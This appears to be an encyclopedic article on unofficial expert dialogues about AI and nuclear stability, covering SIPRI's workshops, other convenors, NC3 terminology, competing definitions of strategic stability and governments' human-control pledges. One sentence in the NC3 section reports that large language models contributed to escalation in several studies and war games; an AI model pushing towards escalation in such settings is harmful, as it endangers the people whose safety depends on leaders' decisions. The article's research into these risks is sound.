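# Multilateral and Russia-inclusive unofficial dialogues on AI and nuclear stability

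## Unofficial dialogue and the nuclear terms it uses

Unofficial dialogues on artificial intelligence and nuclear stability are meetings at which experts from rival nuclear-armed states discuss, without negotiating, how AI might make nuclear war more or less likely. Research institutes and scientists' associations have held them since 2018. The main convenors are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the scientists' movement Pugwash, the European Leadership Network and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The experts come from the United States, Europe, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and elsewhere. They speak for themselves, so a Russian participant's opinion may differ from the Russian government's.

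### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, and agreements reached there can bind their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981 for informal contacts between members of hostile groups or nations. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses "Track 2" for talks that include only people from outside government, and "Track 1.5" for talks in which officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity.

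*Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives a nuclear example of both Track 1.5 and Track 2. The China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two think tanks ran in turn from 2004 to 2019, was Track 1.5 because serving officials and military officers joined the retired ones. NTI's own US-Russian talks on cyber threats to nuclear weapons were Track 2. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants who range from complete outsiders, through people "very close to their governments", to officials acting privately, so the label shows who attended but little about how close they were to government.

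Rivals use these channels partly because the official ones are blocked and partly because officials in formal talks have to repeat their instructions. According to USIP's staff, an official in a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond the talking points, float a "trial balloon" and hear how a policy looks from the other side. Participants can speak even more freely when no officials attend, and if the same people meet for years they may come to trust one another. The usual example of success is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 talks and ended as Track 1.

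Oslo makes unofficial talks look more effective than they usually are, since most never turn into a negotiation. USIP's own experts say such talks work best when they have some connection to formal policy, through confidential briefings, memos or articles by influential participants. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, objects that public arguments for Track 2 mention "building trust" and "common ground" without explaining how either one changes what a state does. The objection is a strong one for AI and nuclear weapons, because an idea from a seminar has to reach somebody who writes doctrine or buys warning systems, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it does.

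### What a convenor's summary can prove

Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The public record is often a convenor's summary, an account that the organisers write and the participants have not agreed to.

Organisers usually say that their published summaries do not record a consensus. In December 2024 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and a think tank called the Strategic Foresight Group held a roundtable on AI and nuclear command for experts from the P5, the countries with permanent seats on the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The Geneva Centre's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) warns that the convenors heard several conflicting views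 and that the text is their "best effort" and "not a consensus document". The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* calls such a text the "sense of the house". Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), on a July 2026 meeting of 20 specialists, has a similar disclaimer.

Such a document is decent evidence that someone raised a point and that the organisers thought it worth recording. It cannot show how many people agreed, which countries they came from, or whether an objection was left out in the drafting. For example, the experts' "key observations" in the Geneva summary include that militaries should not use neural networks, the technology behind language models and computer vision, in any of their systems. It would be startling if experts from all five powers held that view, because all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI,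 as SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. One computer scientist may have pressed the point without anyone objecting, but a reader cannot find out. Another observation, that a human should always decide on nuclear use, deserves more confidence, but only because governments have said it in public, as Presidents Biden and Xi did the month before.

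Signed papers are better evidence of what a particular person believes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Saalman (2019), collects essays by 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States. Most of the essays grew out of talks at a 2018 workshop in Beijing. The experts signed them as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. But the collection includes only people who agreed to write, and they had time to revise their arguments.

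### The chain from sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The American system is relatively well documented. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2024) lists its functions as detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending the forces an authenticated order (an "emergency action message") and keeping control of surviving forces.

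AI could enter nuclear command, control and communications at almost any point. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that discussion has centred on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* uses the same three categories for the parts of the American "system of systems" that it examines.

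Satellites and radars produce more data than people can read quickly, and software could detect a launch or unusual activity sooner. The next step, assessment, is to judge from a signal whether an attack is under way. The standard cautionary example is the Petrov incident of 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, which engineers call a false positive. Su and colleagues also discuss the false negative, a real attack that the system misses, and note that fear of missing one can push a state towards more automation.

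The next link in the chain is the leader. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that an American president who wanted to fire before incoming missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. A decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, interprets or ranks information for a human who decides, might save some of that time, but it would also shape what the leader sees. Nuclear crises have also been so rare that there is very little data for training a machine-learning system. According to Su and colleagues, this shortage drives developers towards large language models, which contributed to escalation in several studies and war games. Nearly everyone in the dialogues agrees that a person must make the decision at this link, but they disagree about how much of the rest of the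 chain that person must control.

After the leader gives the order, communications carry it to the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service lists the American recipients as bombers, submarines and silo-based missiles. Adaptive targeting, the re-aiming of weapons as circumstances change, belongs near this end of the process, as does autonomy in the weapon itself. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once at sea.

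States mean different things by NC3, which tends to go unmentioned in international discussions. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software, whereas the American definition covers a whole infrastructure, from situational awareness to the management of forces. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), which came out of a workshop of fifty specialists, adds that national systems differ technically and have no common performance standards. A pledge to keep some kind of AI "out of NC3" would therefore apply to different systems in China and the United States.

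### Striking first and striking back

Four more terms turn up in nearly every meeting.

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find and could still retaliate after an attacker had destroyed every silo and airfield.

*Counterforce* means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. These attacks can use conventional weapons, such as a missile accurate enough to destroy a silo. This is why experts who worry about whether a country could still retaliate pay so much attention to AI in surveillance and targeting.

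*Launch on warning* is the posture of firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before it lands. If the United States saw missiles heading for its silos and launched from those silos before they were hit, it would be launching on warning. The posture protects vulnerable missiles, but it relies on the sensors being right and on a decision made within ten minutes.

*Entanglement* means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, missiles or command systems. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an opponent who sees a launcher move cannot tell which kind it has. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy who blinded one to win a conventional battle might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

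### Two meanings of strategic stability

The dialogues rely most on the term "strategic stability", which has no agreed meaning. SIPRI alone has used several definitions. Its 2019 volumes use one from the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, in which stability exists when countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. Its October 2025 report, by Su and colleagues, uses one from the American defence specialist Edward Warner, in which stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability).

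The two definitions overlap considerably, since a state that doubts its deterrent will often want to build more missiles. But they can lead to different judgments of the same event. Suppose a country with a small arsenal fears that AI-aided surveillance will expose its missiles, so it doubles their number. Under the 2019 definition, the new missiles may repair stability because they restore the country's confidence that it could retaliate, whereas under the 2025 definition, the build-up is a sign that stability has already failed.

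Or suppose a rival fields software that is said to find submarines but does so badly. Under Podvig's 2019 definition, there is a problem as soon as the submarines' owner loses confidence in them, even if the owner does nothing. Under Warner's 2025 definition, it depends on whether that loss of confidence tempts either side to launch early or build more weapons. An expert who starts from Podvig's definition will want limits on what the rival can see and hit, while one who starts from Warner's could accept weaker limits if other measures removed those temptations.

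Faulty warning software fits neither definition well. The 2019 definition excludes it because no adversary has undermined anything, and the 2025 definition covers it only if a false alarm gives a leader a reason to fire first. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI a few months before Su and colleagues, use only the first-strike half of the 2025 definition. When a participant says that AI threatens strategic stability, it helps to ask which of these meanings they intend.

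Accidents are defined more clearly in the terminology of escalation, the process by which a conventional conflict becomes nuclear. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation. It is *deliberate* when a state intends it, for instance because it is losing a conventional war or believes a nuclear attack on it is imminent. It is *inadvertent* when a state does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, probably because it has crossed a rival's threshold without realising. It is *accidental* when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, as would have happened if Soviet commanders had fired in response to Oko's false report.

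Inadvertent escalation is hard to guard against because thresholds differ from state to state. China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first. The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how close a conventional military operation can come to another state's threshold. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, describes the strikes without that qualification as an attack on nuclear weapons-related infrastructure. SIPRI's more cautious reading seems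 sounder, though in a crisis Pakistan's own reading would have mattered more than either.

The distinction also affects which remedies work, since better testing of warning software might prevent an accident but would not stop a leader who has decided to fire.

### Nuclear forces in late 2026

Experts are holding these discussions while nuclear weapons are under fewer formal limits than at any time in decades. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that all nine nuclear-armed states (the P5 plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) were modernising their arsenals. It estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China had around 620 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, but was expanding its arsenal faster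 than any other state.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. The six months passed without an agreement. The Russian daily Kommersant recalled in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that Moscow had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits and Washington had declined. The Trump administration wanted a wider arrangement that would include China.

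On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, where they reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, Reuters, 2026). Kimball was unimpressed, pointing out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the P5 governments have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and that no negotiations had begun between Washington and either Moscow or Beijing.

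## The meetings: who convened them, who came and how they worked

Meetings on AI and nuclear weapons have multiplied since 2018, but few organisers have set out to have experts from rival nuclear-armed states debate one another. SIPRI did so in four workshops in 2018 and 2019, and very probably again in September 2025. The European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, instead studied the views of officials and specialists in the P5 countries. UNIDIR and Pugwash have mostly gathered broader groups, and they describe participants by profession or region but rarely by nationality.

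Anyone who cites these activities as evidence of Russian or Indian opinion needs to know whether an outside researcher described that opinion or an expert from the country defended it in discussion. A researcher in Stockholm may describe Chinese thinking accurately, but a Chinese expert who defends it in front of an American has to answer objections.

### SIPRI's four workshops

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded a two-year SIPRI project on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules) and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input). SIPRI wanted to know whether nuclear-armed states might race each other for these technologies, and how that would change their nuclear calculations. According to Boulanin (2019), the SIPRI researcher who edited the project's first book, the workshops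 were meant to alert AI experts and nuclear specialists to the connection between their fields, and to let people from different parts of the world compare views. SIPRI suspected that AI would affect nuclear relations differently in the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia, so it held a workshop for each region and then a fourth to bring the regions together.

The first meeting took place in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. According to SIPRI, more than 35 academics, government representatives, and military and technical experts attended from 14 countries: every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, plus Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Boulanin includes the Russians in the Euro-Atlantic group whose views the meeting was meant to collect, and treats the Chinese, Indians, Israelis and Pakistanis as additional participants from other regions.

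The programme combined panels with two break-out sessions, where small groups worked out how military AI might endanger strategic stability and what could reduce the danger. Lora Saalman, who helped to lead the workshop and was also a vice-president of the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, described some of the discussion in the institute's *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies* (2018). Participants observed that an unpredictable "black box" might be useful against an enemy, but that commanders want their own weapons to be predictable. They discussed Article 36, the treaty rule under which states check whether a new weapon is lawful, and some objected that it does not cover decision-support systems. Others suggested peaceful uses for the same technology, such as surveillance to protect nuclear facilities. Saalman does not attribute any of these points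 to a particular person or country.

SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese research institute, co-hosted the second workshop in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018. SIPRI reported that over 35 academic, diplomatic, legal, military and technical experts attended from seven countries: China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. This time the break-out groups built scenarios of crises in places such as the South China Sea and the Korean peninsula, and discussed what machine learning or autonomy would change. In the EastWest Institute's *Saalman and McConnell on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*, Saalman calls this "groundbreaking". She was a co-organiser and therefore not a neutral judge, but it must have been uncommon for Chinese, American and Russian specialists to meet in Beijing and develop nuclear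 crisis scenarios together.

The third workshop met in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019, with the Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan think tank, as co-host. Sri Lanka was a sensible choice because Indians and Pakistanis could meet there without either side hosting. More than 30 experts attended (SIPRI 2019). They came from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, China, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union. Their scenarios dealt with the Indian Ocean and the Indian subcontinent, among other settings.

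The last and smallest of the four meetings took place on 8–9 May 2019 at the Carnegie Corporation's premises in New York, with the EastWest Institute as co-host. According to SIPRI (2019), over 25 experts came from eleven countries: the P5, India, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Turkey. They compared trends across the three regions and finished with a long session on confidence-building measures. The speakers included Pavel Podvig, whose definition of strategic stability SIPRI had adopted. *Nuclear command and control and AI* (Podvig 2019) records his talk.

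Russians, Indians, Pakistanis, Chinese and Americans appear on the lists for all four workshops, so the series was a dialogue between rivals. It was probably closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2, because government representatives attended in Stockholm, and diplomats and military experts attended in the other three cities. Nishida Michiru, who wrote for the Beijing volume, was head of the Disarmament Unit in Japan's foreign ministry. SIPRI did not explain in its notices in what capacity the officials spoke.

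The lists give participants' countries, but not their names or how many came from each country. Thirty-five participants from 14 countries is an average of two or three per country, so "Russia" may mean several people or only one. SIPRI also doesn't say whether it counted its own staff. The team that ran the workshops included a Russian, Petr Topychkanov, a Chinese researcher, Su Fei, and an American, Saalman.

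### From presentations to signed chapters

SIPRI turned each regional workshop into a book. It invited some of the presenters to develop their talks into signed essays, and an editor from the project team added an introduction and a conclusion. The Stockholm volume came out in May 2019, the Beijing volume in October 2019 and the Colombo volume in April 2020. The essays are based on the presentations, so readers learn much more about what the panellists thought than about what happened in the small groups, where rivals had to work through a crisis together.

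The books are also less international than the meetings were. SIPRI lists 14 contributors to the Stockholm volume, none of whom worked for an institution in Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Topychkanov, who had joined SIPRI in 2018 from the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, wrote the chapter on Russian nuclear forces. Boulanin thought it notable that the contributors seemed to reach the same broad conclusion regardless of their country of origin. But if the Russian view comes from a SIPRI researcher, the agreement shows little about whether experts in Moscow and Washington would agree.

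Having only one author per country causes another difficulty. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote the chapter on American forces and concentrated on machine learning, while Topychkanov concentrated on autonomy. Boulanin suggests that the contrast may reflect the two countries' different approaches to AI in nuclear decisions. It may equally reflect Stoutland's and Topychkanov's own interests, and one chapter per country is not enough to separate the two explanations.

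The Beijing volume is much stronger in this respect. Saalman, its editor and only American author, published five Chinese writers, three South Koreans, two Japanese and two Russians. The Chinese authors included an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and an engineer from the China Shipbuilding Information Center. Both work closer to weapons than most academics do. The two Russians, Vasily Kashin and Vadim Kozyulin, were based in Moscow. None of the Indians and Pakistanis who went to Beijing contributed a chapter.

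The Colombo volume, edited by Topychkanov (2020), has eight authors: two Indians, two Russians, two Sri Lankans, one Pakistani and one Dutch researcher. One of the Indians, Sanatan Kulshrestha, is a retired rear admiral who specialised in naval armament. The Pakistani, Saima Aman Sial, worked at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad. Topychkanov acknowledges that many Indian specialists dislike "South Asia" as a frame for nuclear questions because it leaves out China, the threat that worries India most. Chinese experts attended the Colombo workshop, but none wrote for the book.

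In all, 34 people wrote for the three volumes. SIPRI identifies five of them as Chinese, four as Russian, two as Indian and one as Pakistani. That is a respectable sample of Chinese and Russian opinion by the standards of this field, but a very small one of Indian and Pakistani opinion.

The project's last product was *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a report by five SIPRI researchers (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020). SIPRI had first promised it for autumn 2019 but published it in June 2020. The report draws on the workshops and on further events in Geneva and Seoul, but the five researchers take sole responsibility for its views, and much of it is their own research into eight states' military plans. Those states include North Korea, which is not on any of the workshop lists, but not Israel, which was represented in Stockholm. The report's recommendations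 therefore can't be taken as what the Russian, Chinese or Pakistani participants agreed to.

The meetings also did not overcome official secrecy. In SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin says that nuclear-armed states have not been transparent about AI in their nuclear forces, and that answers to how and when they will adopt it "can only be speculative". The whole series predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Its participants discussed image recognition, autonomous vehicles and opaque algorithms, so their essays are a poor guide to what they would think about large language models in a command post.

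SIPRI later brought some of the authors together for a launch in Seoul in February 2020, held with the Swedish embassy. Kozyulin sat on a panel there with Nishida, Saalman and the South Korean nuclear engineer Hwang Il-Soon.

### Studying the P5 from the outside

The European Leadership Network's project was narrower than SIPRI's and focused on how the P5 see the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Alice Saltini, then the network's research coordinator, wrote the main report, published in November 2023. The US State Department sponsored the project, according to the European Leadership Network (2024).

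The network and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) presented the results at a hybrid public event on 21 March 2024. According to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Saltini spoke on Britain's position, Su Fei of SIPRI on China's, Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations on France's, and Oleg Shakirov on Russia's. The US government had paid for the work, but nobody gave a corresponding talk on the US position.

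Each speaker reported on a national debate. Su had followed Chinese writing on the subject, which surged after 2017. Fayet contrasted French officials, who thought the technology too new to judge, with French think tanks, which oppose putting AI into nuclear command. Shakirov said Russia had no formal document on how its military would use AI, although practitioners were discussing how to balance automation with human involvement. This work is useful and probably more systematic than off-the-cuff seminar remarks, but it is a study of rivals' views followed by a panel discussion. Shakirov was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies and Su worked in Stockholm, so people at foreign institutions presented both the Russian and Chinese positions. The project covered only the P5, and VCDNP names no Indian or Pakistani speaker.

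A public event also limits what people can say. Shakirov took little risk in proposing that the P5 write a shared glossary of AI terms, but no serving officer from any of the five countries would admit at such an event to a weakness in his country's warning system.

The German Federal Foreign Office funded SIPRI's 2025 project, which included research, workshops and publications. As part of the project, SIPRI held a workshop on "Priorities at the AI–Nuclear Nexus" on 16–17 June. Sessions covered the integration of AI into nuclear and conventional systems, human involvement in decisions, transparency, and where to draw red lines. SIPRI's notice mentions "invited international experts" but gives neither their number nor their countries, so it does not show whether Russians, Indians or Pakistanis attended. It is safest to class the workshop as a general expert meeting.

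The project's report, by Su and colleagues, appeared that October and is a study of views. Su and her colleagues thank the experts and officials who took part in the project, but they take their evidence from official statements, policy documents and scholarly articles. One of their Chinese sources is an article in the magazine *People's Tribune* by Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in cyberspace governance. In a passage they translated themselves, Lu argues that if AI makes nuclear control systems opaque, people may doubt the information from those systems in an emergency. An article like this has an advantage over remarks at a workshop because its author was addressing Chinese readers and had no foreign audience to reassure, but nobody could ask him what he meant.

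### Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states

On 22–23 September 2025, SIPRI brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm for another workshop, again with Carnegie funding. They discussed whether military AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation or worsens existing ones, and worked through three scenarios. SIPRI says the participants included people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states but does not name the seven.

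If only two of the nine nuclear-armed states were missing, at least one of Russia, India and Pakistan was represented. If North Korea was absent, as it was from the earlier workshops, at least two of those three were represented. The workshop therefore very likely counts as a dialogue between rivals, but this doesn't prove that Russians attended.

The design had changed since 2018. The earlier series devoted a meeting to each region and used panels to educate people about the technology, with scenarios as a supplement. In 2025 SIPRI built the whole workshop around scenarios and aimed to develop specific measures for reducing risk. The organisers also had a starting point in the paper on escalation that Chernavskikh and Palayer had published that June as the beginning of a longer enquiry. SIPRI refers readers to the paper in its notice of the workshop.

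SIPRI announced that the discussions would feed into a forthcoming publication. Its *Annual Review 2025* (2026) confirms the date of the workshop but includes no such publication among the year's selected titles. In January 2026 SIPRI published a paper by Wilfred Wan on "multidomain" escalation, but this appears to be separate from the promised publication, because Carnegie funded the workshop and the Global Challenges Foundation supported the paper, according to the foundation's *Addressing multidomain nuclear escalation risk* (2026). Until SIPRI publishes something that it ties to the September meeting, the workshop is evidence that experts from most nuclear-armed states were still willing to talk, but there is very little evidence of what they concluded.

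### Larger gatherings with wider aims

UNIDIR launched its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in 2024 and built on that network to hold a global conference in March 2025. It held a second on 18–19 June 2026, at the Palais des Nations in Geneva and online. UNIDIR (2026) describes the conferences as a neutral platform for policymakers, diplomats, soldiers, companies, academics and civil society. They cover AI in security and defence as a whole, from deepfakes and cyber operations to autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR's account does not mention nuclear weapons.

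These conferences are general expert meetings. UNIDIR emphasises that the work gives a voice to under-represented perspectives from all five of the UN's regional groups and "transcends geopolitical barriers". Covering every regional group does not show that rivals attended, however. Organisers could do so without inviting anybody from Russia, China, India or Pakistan, because Russia shares the Eastern European group with Poland and Ukraine, and the other three all belong to the Asia-Pacific group. UNIDIR's account does not list participants' nationalities. The timetable was linked to diplomacy. UNIDIR held the first conference shortly before the deadline for governments and others to send the UN Secretary-General their views on military AI, so participants had somewhere to send their ideas.

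Pugwash is older than any of these projects and is known largely for bringing scientists together across the Cold War divide. The 63rd Pugwash Conference met in Hiroshima in November 2025 to mark 80 years since the atomic bombings. The Trebuchet's *Pugwash Conferences* (2026) describes its emphasis as peace, dialogue and nuclear disarmament, so it was a general conference rather than a dialogue on AI. It is not established who attended from Russia, India or Pakistan.

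The Rome consultation of 13 July 2026 was more relevant. Pugwash invited 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry for one day. They discussed the general challenges of AI, its use in nuclear warning and command, its possible use in verifying arms control, and lessons for governing AI from the control of nuclear and other weapons. The meeting tried to close a gap between professions, because AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons and governments know little about how companies build their systems. Participants particularly welcomed industry's presence, and the mix of specialists perhaps made the meeting more useful because they could correct each other's technical mistakes. Pugwash gives the participants' disciplines but not their nationalities, and this general expert meeting should not be counted as an East–West exchange.

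A much larger meeting on many of the same concerns began the next day. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War ran from 14 to 16 July, first in the grounds of the Pope's summer residence at Castel Gandolfo and then in Rome. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) initiated it with an existing laureates' assembly, and the Vatican hosted it, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Pugwash was an organising partner and sent at least eight people, including its secretary general, Karen Hallberg. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) puts total attendance at more than 200.

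The 2026 assembly was modeled on a July 2025 meeting at the University of Chicago, where about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts held off-the-record panels on nuclear war. Pugwash was among the hosts. According to its *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), participants discussed AI in nuclear command systems and raised ideas such as requiring two people to act together. The 2026 assembly kept the expert panels, added working groups, and admitted religious leaders, AI industry representatives and AI workers.

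Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) states that the assembly wanted to create "public awareness and momentum". Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that participants finished by issuing a declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. The assembly combined a large expert meeting with a public campaign, unlike a seminar among rivals, which does not need a joint text and might well break up over one. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) lists its adviser Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear analyst, on one of the panels. Russian and Pakistani attendance is not established.

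### The meetings compared

The table gives the number of participants and their countries if the organisers have stated them. "Not stated" means that the organisers did not give this information in their accounts, and does not imply absence.

| Meeting | Convenors and known funders | Attendance | Russians, Indians and Pakistanis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 22–23 May 2018 | SIPRI; Carnegie | Over 35, from 14 countries | All three | Dialogue between rivals |
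| Beijing, 6–7 September 2018 | SIPRI and CICIR; Carnegie | Over 35, from 7 countries | All three | Dialogue between rivals |
| Colombo, 25–26 February 2019 | SIPRI and Pathfinder Foundation; Carnegie | Over 30, from 7 countries, Taiwan and the EU | All three | Dialogue between rivals |
| New York, 8–9 May 2019 | SIPRI and EastWest Institute; Carnegie | Over 25, from 11 countries | All three | Dialogue between rivals |
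| P5 perspectives, public event on 21 March 2024 | European Leadership Network and VCDNP; US State Department | Four speakers; audience not stated | One speaker on Russia; no Indian or Pakistani speaker | Study of rivals' views |
| Global conferences, March 2025 and June 2026 | UNIDIR | Numbers not stated | Not stated | General expert meeting |
| AI–nuclear workshop, 16–17 June 2025 | SIPRI; German Federal Foreign Office | Not stated | Not stated | General expert meeting, feeding a study |
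| Stockholm, 22–23 September 2025 | SIPRI; Carnegie | Seven of nine nuclear-armed states, unnamed | At least one of the three | Very likely a dialogue between rivals |
| Hiroshima, November 2025 | Pugwash | Not established | Not established | General conference |
| Rome, 13 July 2026 | Pugwash | 20 specialists | Not stated | General expert meeting |
| Castel Gandolfo and Rome, 14–16 July 2026 | IPPNW and the laureates' assembly, with Pugwash as a partner; Vatican as host | Over 200 | One Indian named; others not established | General expert meeting and campaign |

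The rows are less independent than they look, because a small circle of people keeps reappearing. Su Fei helped to run three of the SIPRI workshops, spoke for the European Leadership Network's project and was first author of the 2025 report. Saalman co-led the Stockholm, Beijing and New York workshops and co-wrote both of SIPRI's main reports. The circle extends beyond Europe. CISS, the Islamabad institute where Sial worked, published the proceedings of a general expert meeting that included a session on military AI (CISS 2025). The speakers in that session were Topychkanov, by then back at IMEMO in Moscow; Saltini, who had moved to an American research centre; Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who had written for SIPRI's Stockholm volume; and Zafar Khan, a Pakistani scholar.

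People who have met before spend less time on definitions and can disagree without offence. But when a SIPRI report, a European Leadership Network panel and a conference in Islamabad reach similar conclusions, it may be because the same half-dozen people carried them from one to the next.

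## The case for putting human control of nuclear decisions first

Nuclear-armed states agree on little about nuclear weapons, but most have endorsed human control over the decision to use them. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the P5, India and Pakistan have all done so in some form, while Israel and North Korea have not. Experts in several of the dialogues want governments to secure this principle first and leave harder questions about software and weapons until later.

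Governments would give up little by adopting the principle, and it guards against the worst outcome. No nuclear-armed state says it wants a machine to order a nuclear strike, so none would have to abandon a publicly acknowledged plan. Officials would not need to settle what counts as AI or where nuclear command begins and ends, because a person would have to make the decision whatever system was in use. The promise would also already be in place if better software later made delegation tempting. According to Pugwash, the Rome workshop of July 2026 reached a similar view on timing, holding that the difficulty of verification should not delay early agreement on core norms, including the norm that AI must never make the final decision.

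*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests there "might" be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on others in either field. The centre's staff have started a project to look for measures that Beijing and Washington could both accept.

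### What governments have promised

Three of the P5, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave the fullest version of this commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a July working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order. How much the promise covers depends on which actions are "critical", a term the paper does not define. The opening paragraph also condemns Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow could hardly have signed the same text.

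In September 2024 almost the same language appeared at the Seoul summit of Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a conference series for governments, companies and researchers. The summit's outcome text, the "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*), calls human control of these actions "especially crucial". More than 60 countries endorsed it, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies. They included Pakistan and the three countries that wrote the 2022 paper. China attended but did not sign, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The blueprint is not binding.

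Two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a shorter wording. The table compares it with other official wordings that the Arms Control Association collected. The Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

| Government | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | The decision and critical steps before and after it |
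| China and US, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general, without singling out nuclear ones |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons generally, with no steps specified |
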